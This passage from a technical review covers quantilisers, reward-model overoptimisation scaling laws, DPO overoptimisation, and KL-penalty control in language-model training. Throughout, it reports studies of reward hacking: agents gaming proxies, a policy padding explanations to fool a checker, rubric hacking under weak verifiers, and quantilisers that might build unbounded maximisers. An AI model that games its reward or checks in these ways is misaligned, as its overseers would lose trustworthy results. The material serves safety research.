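| 0.01 | 0.026 | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 1.23 | −0.90 |

When the base policy's average hidden cost is as large as the spread of the scores, the rule yields near-imitation. It never yields pure maximisation here unless $k$ is zero, because the average score of the top fraction grows far more slowly than $1/q$ as $q$ shrinks.

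The best $q$ in the four-action example moves in jumps because there are so few actions. For $k$ below 0.07, the rule always selects D. The best fraction is 0.2 for $k$ between 0.07 and 0.27, and 0.5 between 0.27 and 0.77. Above 0.77, the base policy has the best guarantee. The first jump comes at 0.07 because a base cost of 0.07 placed entirely on D gives it a hidden cost of 7 points, which brings it level with C.

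Choosing $q$ this way requires an estimate of $k$, and underestimating $k$ is much worse than overestimating it. A designer who believes that $k$ is 0.01 sets $q$ to 0.026. If $k$ is really 0.1, the guarantee is about −1.5, whereas imitation would have guaranteed −0.1. A designer who believes that $k$ is 0.1 sets $q$ to 0.18. If $k$ is really 0.01, the guarantee is still 1.4, compared with 1.9 for the best $q$.

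Nobody can work out $k$ from the proxy scores, because $k$ measures the gap between those scores and a true reward that designers usually cannot observe. This also makes the choice hard to automate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives its quantilising agent a fixed threshold, and lists as an open question when one could define a "parameter free" agent that adapts the threshold as it interacts with its environment. Under the rule above, such an agent could learn the distribution of proxy scores from experience, but it would also need some evidence about hidden cost to set the threshold.

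### Successes and disasters

The trade-off is easiest to see in a task that an action either solves or doesn't. Suppose the base policy solves it once in 1,000 tries and the proxy identifies solutions correctly. To solve it nearly every time, the designer needs $q = 0.001$, or about 10 bits of selection. Suppose also that one base action in a million causes a disaster. If the proxy scores all the disastrous actions as solutions, the quantiliser will take one once in 1,000 uses.

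More generally, if the base policy succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $d$, then for any $q$ of at least $s$ the quantiliser succeeds with probability $s/q$ and causes a disaster with probability at most $d/q$. The worst-case number of disasters per success is therefore $d/s$ for every such $q$, which in this example is one disaster per 1,000 successes. The base policy has the same ratio but averages 1,000 actions per success, so in the worst case quantilising produces successes faster without reducing the number of disasters per success. Setting $q$ below $s$ only raises the cap on disasters, because the success rate is already at its maximum.

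Whether to quantilise at all depends on how bad the disaster is. If a success is worth 1 and a disaster loses $H$, the guaranteed value per use is $(s - dH)/q$, which is positive only if $H$ is below $s/d$, or 1,000 in the example. The best fraction is then $q = s$, but if $H$ is above $s/d$, the guarantee is negative at every $q$ and it would be better to leave the system switched off.

Harder tasks have a worse ratio of disaster to success unless their disasters are correspondingly rarer. If the base policy solves a task only once in a million tries, the designer needs about 20 bits of optimisation, which could make a one-in-a-million disaster certain. To keep the worst-case risk at one in 1,000, the disaster's base rate would have to be one in a billion.

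Checking that a base policy is this safe is difficult. If an auditor examines $N$ base actions and finds no disasters, the 95% upper confidence limit on the disaster rate is about $3/N$. Using $q = 0.001$ with at most a 1% chance of disaster per use requires a base rate no higher than one in 100,000, so the auditor would need to examine about 300,000 actions and find no disasters. The auditor must also be able to recognise a disaster.

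### Repeated uses and sequences of steps

A risk that looks acceptable for one use may not be acceptable for many. If the risk of disaster is one in 1,000 per use, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.5% after 100 uses and 63% after 1,000. For the base policy, the chance over 1,000 uses is 0.1%. Keeping the total below 1% over 1,000 uses limits the risk per use to one in 100,000, so $q$ must be 0.1. The system then solves the task 1% of the time, which gives about ten solutions in 1,000 uses.

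When a system quantilises every step of a longer plan, the caps multiply. Halving the options at each of ten steps ($q = 0.5$) can make a particular sequence of ten choices $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. With $q = 0.1$ at each step, the factor is ten billion. If a harm requires ten particular choices, each of which the base policy makes half the time, its base probability is one in 1,024, but the system with $q = 0.5$ may cause it with certainty. To keep the cap for the whole sequence at 1,000, a designer would need $q$ to be about 0.50 at each of ten steps, or about 0.93 at each of a hundred.

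The multiplication matters only for harms that build up across steps. Taylor analysed the case where the steps are independent rounds and each harm belongs to a single round. The total expected harm is then still at most $1/q$ times the base policy's. This bound no longer applies once a choice changes which situations come later.

A designer could instead quantilise whole plans, ranking them and drawing from the best 10%. The cap is then 10 however long the plan is, but the benefit per round shrinks with length. Over 100 independent rounds with normally distributed scores, the top 10% of whole sequences beat the average by 17.5 standard deviations of a single round's score, or 0.175 per round. Quantilising each round separately at the same $q$ gains 1.75 per round. Good and bad luck average out over a long sequence, so even the best tenth of sequences score only slightly above average per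 round. This helps to explain why, as MIRI mentions, ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

Vanessa Kosoy developed an alternative for sequential decisions in two April 2018 posts, listed on the *Quantilization* topic page of LessWrong, a discussion forum about AI and rationality. She uses a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and its action in each state determines the probabilities of the next one. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. The base policy's average penalty is at most $k$. This average weights each state's penalty by the time the policy spends there, and may give later times less weight.

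Kosoy's "quantilal" policy is the one with the best guaranteed reward against every such penalty. If $Z_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and $Z_p(s)$ the base policy's share, the guarantee is

$$\text{average reward under } \pi \;-\; k \cdot \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_p(s)}.$$

This has the same form as Taylor's guarantee, but the cap applies to states rather than to actions or sequences. If the new policy spends 2% of its time in a state where the base policy spends 0.1%, and no other state has a higher ratio, the deduction is $20k$. The agent can take unusual actions at many steps without multiplying the deduction, as long as it does not spend much more time in any one state than the base policy does.

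There is no longer a "top fraction" to sample from, because an agent cannot freely choose what share of its time to spend in each state. It may have to pass through one state to reach another. Kosoy proved that a suitable policy still exists and that, when later rewards shrink by a constant factor per step, it can depend on the current state alone. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may need to choose actions at random. An algorithm can compute it in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

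The method requires a complete model of how actions lead to states, and the penalty can depend only on the current state. If a harm comes from a combination of earlier steps, the state has to include a record of them. Recording ten yes-or-no facts about the past can multiply the number of states by 1,024. Kosoy left unknown and partially observable environments to future work.

### Carey's tests

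Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, giving the agents a proxy that differed from the true score. In Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to stay up and move forward, and the proxy was its average forward lean at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, while the true score subtracted a penalty for the time the ball spent trapped between two bumpers, where it can collect points indefinitely.

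The base policy in each task was a set of recorded human games: 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey ranked the games by proxy score, kept the top fraction $q$, and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves in them. He compared the results with a network that copied all the games and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the proxy. He gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for $q$ when describing the method, but plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

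The maximisers all gamed their proxies. The car sat on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Every quantiliser got a better true score than the maximiser in the same task, but only the quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ in Hopper clearly outperformed imitation. Larger fractions in Hopper made little difference, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's statement that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore true of the proxy maximisers but not of imitation.

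The pattern doesn't follow the theory either. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where Taylor's guarantee applies, because the hidden part of its reward can only be a penalty. It is also the only one where lowering $q$ had no clear effect on the proxy score, so the smaller fractions were apparently not optimising harder. Carey notes two gaps between theory and practice: the quantiliser has only a sample of games rather than the base policy, and the trained network only approximates the games it copies. The sample size is a serious limit at small fractions, since the best 1% is about 38 games in Hopper but only four in Video Pinball.

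Hopper also suited the method because, among the human games, leaning forward went along with moving well, so the best 1% by proxy also had better true scores. The maximiser, which did not have to copy human games, leaned forward without walking. The tests support the claim that selecting among human games avoids the worst exploits of a proxy. They do not give a value of $q$ to use elsewhere, since the one that worked best in Hopper did worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

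### Where a trusted base policy could come from

Every guarantee so far assumes that the base policy is safe. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems in building agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask where such a policy would come from. The usual answer is human behaviour, which a designer cannot write down as a formula. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) suggests training a generative model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would do the task, but he adds that the model might then imitate someone who only thinks they are good.

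A more accurate model of human behaviour doesn't necessarily make a quantiliser better. A model that predicted a person almost perfectly might put nearly all its probability on a single action in each situation, leaving a quantiliser with a moderate $q$ nothing to choose from. A less accurate model offers more varied actions, but some of them are prediction errors. A small $q$ could then select actions that no person would have taken, and the safety of human behaviour is little evidence that those actions are safe.

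Demski and Garrabrant also warn that lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while the risk grows until "(possibly sudden) failure". Suppose that the top-scoring 0.01% of the base policy's actions are harmful and the rest are harmless. The quantiliser picks a harmful action 0.1% of the time at $q = 0.1$, 1% of the time at $q = 0.01$, 10% of the time at $q = 0.001$ and every time at $q = 0.0001$. A designer who runs 20 trials at each setting has a 98% chance of seeing no harmful actions at $q = 0.1$ and an 82% chance at $q = 0.01$, and the proxy score improves each time $q$ is lowered.

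Taylor's cap does offer some protection. Dividing $q$ by ten makes any action at most ten times as likely, so a designer who moves in small steps and tests enough at each one will get some warning. If failures occur in 0.1% of trials, the designer needs about 3,000 trials, not twenty, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Researchers also disagree about whether a quantiliser would remain one. An agent that only wants a good enough result could get it by building a maximiser. MIRI's notice argues that a quantiliser avoids this if delegating to a maximiser would be bizarre under the base policy. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that quantilisers would preserve their own method when they improve themselves or build successors. The cap reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If the base policy builds a maximiser with probability one in a million, a quantiliser with $q = 0.001$ builds one with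 probability at most one in 1,000. That plan may well rank near the top, because maximisers are good at raising scores, and the maximiser itself would have no cap. In a later post, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski (2020) wrote that he was beginning to suspect that quantilisers "aren't the right starting point".

### Quantilisers and limited maximisers

In November 2021, a contributor to LessWrong argued that a quantiliser is effectively a perfect maximiser that has to describe its strategy in at most $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output, but he said they were generally not satisfied with the idea. He therefore considered quantilisers a failure too.

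If the base distribution halves a strategy's probability for each extra bit in its description, a strategy that takes $n$ bits to describe has a base probability of roughly $2^{-n}$. A quantiliser with a fraction of about that size therefore does at least as well as the best $n$-bit strategy. Conversely, a maximiser can use a random number generator with a fixed seed to list samples from the base distribution. About one in every $1/q$ samples falls in the top fraction $q$, so stating the position of the first such sample takes about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. Each agent can therefore match the other's proxy score, give or take a constant number of bits.

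The argument is a good reason not to quantilise over arbitrary programs, but its conclusion about safety doesn't follow for quantilising over human behaviour. The first half of the argument needs a distribution that gives short programs more weight, so that a brief instruction to build something dangerous has a substantial probability. A base policy modelled on human conduct can give the same instruction a probability far below $2^{-n}$. The second half shows only that the limited maximiser can score as well as the quantiliser. The maximiser always picks the best strategy it can describe, with no cap on that strategy's probability, so the hidden harm can be much higher at the same score.

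### Quantilising a generative model

Jermyn raises a more practical doubt about quantilisers built from generative models. The obvious method is to draw about $1/q$ outputs and return the best, which takes about 1,000 draws for 10 bits of optimisation and about a million for 20. He thinks developers would probably gain more capability by training a larger model for longer. He also sees no net gain in safety, because any quantiliser powerful enough to beat the underlying model has moved away from the behaviour that made the model trustworthy. With enough draws, the sample might include a brilliant biologist's best plan, but it might also include the output of a deceptive AI that the model is imitating.

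One commenter on Jermyn's post argued that he makes the wrong comparison, because quantilisers should be safer than agents that do not start from a generative model, and nobody expected them to be safer than the generative model itself. The commenter also thought that the extra computation for sampling might be avoidable, for example by training a second model on the selected outputs, and that an unsafe training distribution was a bigger worry than the trade-off set by $q$. Another reader pointed out that the guarantee disappears if hidden cost is unbounded. Jermyn agreed, and doubted that useful bounds exist.

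A third commenter proposed feeding the model's own outputs back into its training, so that the standard of its work improves over time and developers need not ask it for the world's best work. Jermyn replied that he thought a gradual path from the median human to a very dangerous model was entirely possible. The caps support his worry, because they multiply across rounds if developers quantilise in each one, just as they multiply across the steps of a plan.

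## At what point does more optimisation make results worse?

The guarantees for quantilisers describe the worst case. Finding where true reward starts to fall takes experiments, and having people judge a fresh batch of outputs at every setting is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold model instead of human judges.

### The gold-model experiment

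Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions. The base policy was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human-written answers. It produced pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the researchers labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation did not use.

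The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning with PPO, an algorithm that samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the network in small steps to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The KL coefficient was zero in nearly all of the PPO runs. With both methods, the average proxy score kept rising, while the average gold score rose and then fell.

Gold scores change much less smoothly on single prompts than on average. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 both returned the same muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. A peak in the average is therefore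 a poor guide to the best setting for any particular prompt.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, in nats, and set the base policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found by trial and error that the gold score $R$ follows a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

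The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. (The paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient.) For best-of-$n$, $a$ is the initial gain per unit of distance, and $b$ determines how quickly that gain shrinks.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. When they later extended the experiment to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, the formula predicted the new results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so the researchers doubt that it holds near the base policy, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse.

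Each peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\ln d - b$, so $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and

$$d = e^{\,a/b - 1}.$$

Substituting these back gives the other quantities that a designer would want.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | $a^2/(4b^2)$ | $e^{2a/b - 2}$ |
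| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

(A figure caption in the paper gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Small changes in the constants can move the peak a lot. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak for best-of-$n$ is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Raising $b$ to 0.25 moves it to 4 nats, or about 150 samples. For reinforcement learning, lowering $a/b$ by 0.5 divides the KL at the peak by $e$ (about 2.7).

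The curves are fairly flat near the top. Stopping at half the peak's KL yields 91% of the maximum gain for best-of-$n$ and 95% for reinforcement learning, while stopping at twice the peak's KL yields 83% and 92%. In the example with $b = 0.2$, best-of-61 would get 91% of the gain of best-of-1,400. If the formulas hold, a designer who is unsure where the peak lies loses less by stopping at half the peak's KL than at twice it.

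A designer still cannot locate the peak without a gold model, because $a$ and $b$ describe the gold score and can only be estimated from gold scores. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, and Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. The constants change smoothly with proxy size, so within one experimental setup a researcher can predict them for an untested proxy, but finding that trend requires gold scores for other proxies.

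### Why the gold score turns down

Normally distributed errors do little damage in the simple model of *On Goodhart's law*, and they cannot produce a peak. If the true reward is also normally distributed and independent of this noise, its expected value rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in proxy score:

$$\frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

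If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy score is real.

A fall requires some other kind of error, which Gao and colleagues think comes mainly from outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it in answers that are far too long. They attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and $a$ to noise, and most of $b$ to unfamiliar outputs. This is their interpretation, which they did not test separately.

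### What moves the peak

Larger proxies have a smaller $b$, so the peak comes later and is higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of $a$ fitted every proxy size, and only $b$ changed. More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation.

Policy size had little effect on the point at which more optimisation made results worse. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimising each against a small proxy and then a large one. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. They caution that they tested only two sizes.

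Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$, both to reach the peak gold score and to fall from it, so a KL budget that suits one method can be far too loose or too tight for the other. In reinforcement learning, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods look more alike if we measure optimisation by the proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

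Perhaps the most surprising result is that the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues trained a policy against a proxy, each with 1.2 billion parameters, using several KL coefficients. When they plotted gold score against KL, all the runs followed the same curve. A larger coefficient only made the run settle at an earlier point on it, which a developer could also have reached by stopping an unpenalised run early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. This is compatible with the proof that a tilted policy has the highest proxy reward for its KL, since that proof does not cover true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings.

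They also calculated the effect of periodically training a new proxy on fresh comparisons. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same for each new proxy and the distances $d$ add up, splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the gold score and moves its peak to $k$ times the old distance. The calculation must fail for large $k$, because each round becomes too short for the formula to apply. The experiments did not include repeated rounds.

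### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best-known way to train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. It rearranges the formula for the tilted policy to express the reward as $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/p(y))$ plus a constant for each prompt, then adjusts the network until these log ratios predict which answer people preferred. DPO has no separate proxy score for the policy to exploit, so one might hope that over-optimisation would disappear.

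Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that more optimisation can make results worse with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. With loose KL limits, the models typically did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and got worse from there.

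Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a hump but don't determine its shape. Standard training statistics didn't help locate the peak, because the training loss and the accuracy of the implied reward were both only weakly related to the win rate.

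Their explanation is that a finite set of comparisons leaves the policy underdetermined. Suppose the data contain two answers, each preferred to the other once, and a third possible answer never appears. If the base policy makes the first two equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. The trained policy could therefore split all its probability evenly between those two, or give almost all of it to the third answer and split the rest evenly between them.

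The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost at once and reached a much higher KL than the larger models at the same $\beta$. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline. In a direct method, the same network serves as both policy and implied reward model, so the larger networks may have done better because they were larger proxies. That would be consistent with the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters.

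### The same KL in models of different sizes

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) later used the same three Pythia sizes and the same summarisation task, but replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its outputs varied without comparing them to a base policy. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, runs with the entropy bonus over-optimised at every size. At $10^{-7}$, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably, but the middle-sized model, with 2.8 billion, did not. It over-optimised at that rate and at half of it, with all six strengths of the bonus, and never beat its starting point.

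KL grew roughly linearly in the small and large models without their collapsing immediately, but the middle model, with 2.8 billion parameters, over-optimised severely at similar KL values. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the tolerable KL budget depends on the model. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they ran each configuration once and the middle model's result could be partly chance. They judged summaries with GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, but their main claims rest on training measurements.

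Runs with an ordinary KL penalty stayed stable at the higher learning rate for all three sizes. According to the paper, a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back, whereas the entropy bonus grows as the policy's outputs become less likely and so can reward further drift. This is consistent with the early-stopping result, because a penalty can keep a policy short of the peak without raising it.

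*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used larger and more recent models. Its gold model had 32 billion parameters, and its proxies were language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that judged which of two stories was better. The paper used their verdicts to train story-writing policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with an online version of DPO, which keeps generating new pairs from the current policy. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, larger policies peaked earlier. The two smallest peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion policy at around step 320, and the 8-billion policy at around step 130. With judges that gave only a verdict, this pattern did not appear, and larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

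The apparent conflict with the finding that larger policies do not over-optimise sooner may come from how the peaks were measured. Raychev and colleagues located them by training step, while the 2022 experiment used KL, and a larger policy may cover more KL distance in each step. Raychev and colleagues also stress that the curves do not identify a cause.

The same researchers varied the KL coefficient, $\beta$, from 0.1 down to 0.002 with a verdict-only judge. The peak gold rating on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into points, was highest at the weakest setting, rising from 357 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$. If there was a hacking threshold, it lay beyond the range they tested. A developer who had chosen 0.1 to be safe would have missed most of the available improvement.

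### Checkers and rubrics

Much recent training checks answers with a program or a language model instead of a reward model trained on preferences, and the checker's mistakes can produce the same rise and fall. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a language model decided which criteria the answer met. The weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria, and the strong checker, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%.

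Under the weak checker, the policy's results on HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. Under the strong checker, they were still improving at the end. In the medical runs with the weak checker, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The increase was similar for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so size again made little difference. With the strong checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

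A checker's overall error rate does not determine whether a peak appears. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. In their task, a program allows or blocks an action using ten features, and a 4-billion-parameter model has to name the features that led to the decision. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the researchers could work out every correct explanation and calculate the true reward exactly. They then trained the model against checkers with different faults.

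One checker tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so it could not detect padding. The model learned to pad its answers, in one example naming eight features when three were enough. The checker's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871. Another checker tested only whether the decision was right. Every answer soon passed, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps, and the true score fell slightly. A third checker could not distinguish certain related features, but training with it raised the true score almost as much as training with the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the padding experiment ten times and found harm every time, clearly in seven, but the amount varied and they could not explain why.

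Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for the turning point when a checker accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let $A$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $h$ the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct answers is $A(1-h)$, and it falls whenever

$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} > (1-h)\,\frac{dA}{dt}.$$

For example, if the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, accepted correct answers fall from 54% to 48% of all answers. The problem can compound, because training reinforces wrong answers more strongly the more often they occur among the accepted ones.

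They also prove that nobody can find this point from the training record alone. Suppose the same checker is used in two situations, and every answer it accepts is correct in the first but some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, so the prompts, answers, rewards and network weights follow the same distribution in both. Any alarm based on them would go off equally often. A developer needs outside information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of accepted answers.

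Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. This pattern is compatible with the proof by Moya and colleagues, but the proof means that the signal is not guaranteed to work. Mahmoud and colleagues could tell that it worked only by comparing it with the panel's score.

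### Gold models as stand-ins for people

A gold-model experiment can detect the proxy's errors only where the proxy differs from the gold model, which Gao and colleagues name as their main limitation. Human labels can also differ from what people want. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. If both models overrate an output, the experiment counts it as an improvement, so the measured peak may come later than the point at which people would be worse off. The peak could also come too early if the gold model underrates unfamiliar outputs that people would like.

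Shared errors are likely when the gold model and the proxies have a common origin. Both used the GPT-3 architecture in the 2022 experiment, and Raychev and colleagues built everything from the Qwen3 family. Aouad and colleagues had a much larger gold model, but size alone doesn't make a reward model's scores match human judgements of outputs absent from its training data.

Raychev and colleagues give some direct evidence of the problem. Their gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but they had no such check for stories written by an optimised policy. In one setting, 94% of a highly rated policy's stories began with the same line. When the researchers had a different large model compare the policies that the two kinds of judge rated best, it preferred the gold model's choices in 42 of 80 cases, which does not clearly confirm the gold model's ratings.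 Mahmoud and colleagues found a sharper disagreement. Even after training with the strong checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

The exact task used by Arunkumar and colleagues avoids this difficulty, but it is far narrower than anything people want a general assistant for. Gao and colleagues expect that their formulas may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their own models were too weak to do.

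## How do developers set the KL penalty when training language models?

A developer without a gold model cannot tell at what divergence true reward starts to fall, but still has to choose how to limit divergence. One option is to fix the coefficient β and accept whatever divergence results. The other is to set a target divergence and have the training software adjust β to reach it. The two are equivalent at the optimum, but most runs stop well before the optimum.

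### Steering towards a KL target

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used both options. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles, with a reward model built from human choices. Runs that shared a β but started from different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target $K$ and updated β during training:

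$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - K}{K},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

The controller calculates the percentage by which the current divergence is above or below the target. It limits this error to 20% in either direction, then raises or lowers β by a tenth of that percentage. If the target is 6 nats and β is 0.1, a divergence of 6.6 nats is an error of 10%, so β rises by 1% to 0.101. At 9 nats the error is 50%, which the controller limits to 20%, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. At 3 nats the divergence is 50% below the target, which is again limited to 20%, so β falls by 2% to 0.098.

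Each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. This keeps training smooth but makes the controller slow. Every run starts at zero divergence, so the controller begins by lowering β. If the policy needs 100 updates to come within 20% of the target, β will have fallen to 13% of its starting value, and the policy may overshoot before β has risen enough to restrain it.

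An adaptive coefficient can also lower the reward late in a run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO with and without a controller that started at β = 0.05. With the controller, the reward began to drop partway through training, because the policy had moved so far from its starting point that the penalty dominated the reward. Without any penalty, PPO kept a high reward but the policy ended much further from its starting point.

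In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert traces the idea of adjusting β during training to the original PPO paper, where one variant doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target. He says that developers have since returned to a small fixed β, or to no KL penalty. TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its adaptive controller.

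### Computing the penalty from sampled text

The software uses the policy's responses during training to estimate the divergence. It runs each response through both the policy and the base policy, and takes the difference in log probability at each token. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for PPO. Each token's reward is $-\beta\ln(\pi/p)$, where $\pi$ and $p$ are its probabilities under the policy and the base policy. The last token's reward also includes the reward model's score for the whole response.

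For example, suppose β is 0.1 and the policy gives a token probability 0.5 where the base policy gave it 0.25. The log ratio is 0.69, so the penalty lowers the reward by 0.069. If the next token has probability 0.2 under the policy and 0.4 under the base policy, the penalty term raises the reward by the same amount. A single response can therefore have a negative estimated divergence, although the true average over responses cannot be negative.

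One common estimator reduces this noise by replacing the log ratio with $\rho - 1 - \ln\rho$, where $\rho = p/\pi$. This is never negative, and it averages to the same KL divergence because $\rho$ averages 1 over the policy's own outputs, provided the policy can produce everything the base policy can. For the two tokens above, it gives 0.19 and 0.31 instead of 0.69 and −0.69.

Two KL estimators with the same average can still train a model differently. Some programs subtract the penalty from the reward, while others add it to the loss and differentiate through it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) cites an analysis in which several common estimators produced biased gradients, meaning the average update did not point in the direction that the intended penalty would give.

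### What β does in direct preference optimisation

In DPO, β converts preferences into changes of probability. Let $g$ be the log ratio of the preferred answer, $\ln(\pi/p)$, minus that of the rejected one. DPO models the chance that people prefer the first answer as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta g}}.$$

If people prefer one answer over another 73% of the time, $\beta g$ has to be 1. With β = 0.5, the gap $g$ is 2 nats, and training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer against the other by about 7. With β = 0.1, the gap is 10 nats, and training multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A smaller β therefore requires a larger change in the odds to express the same preference.

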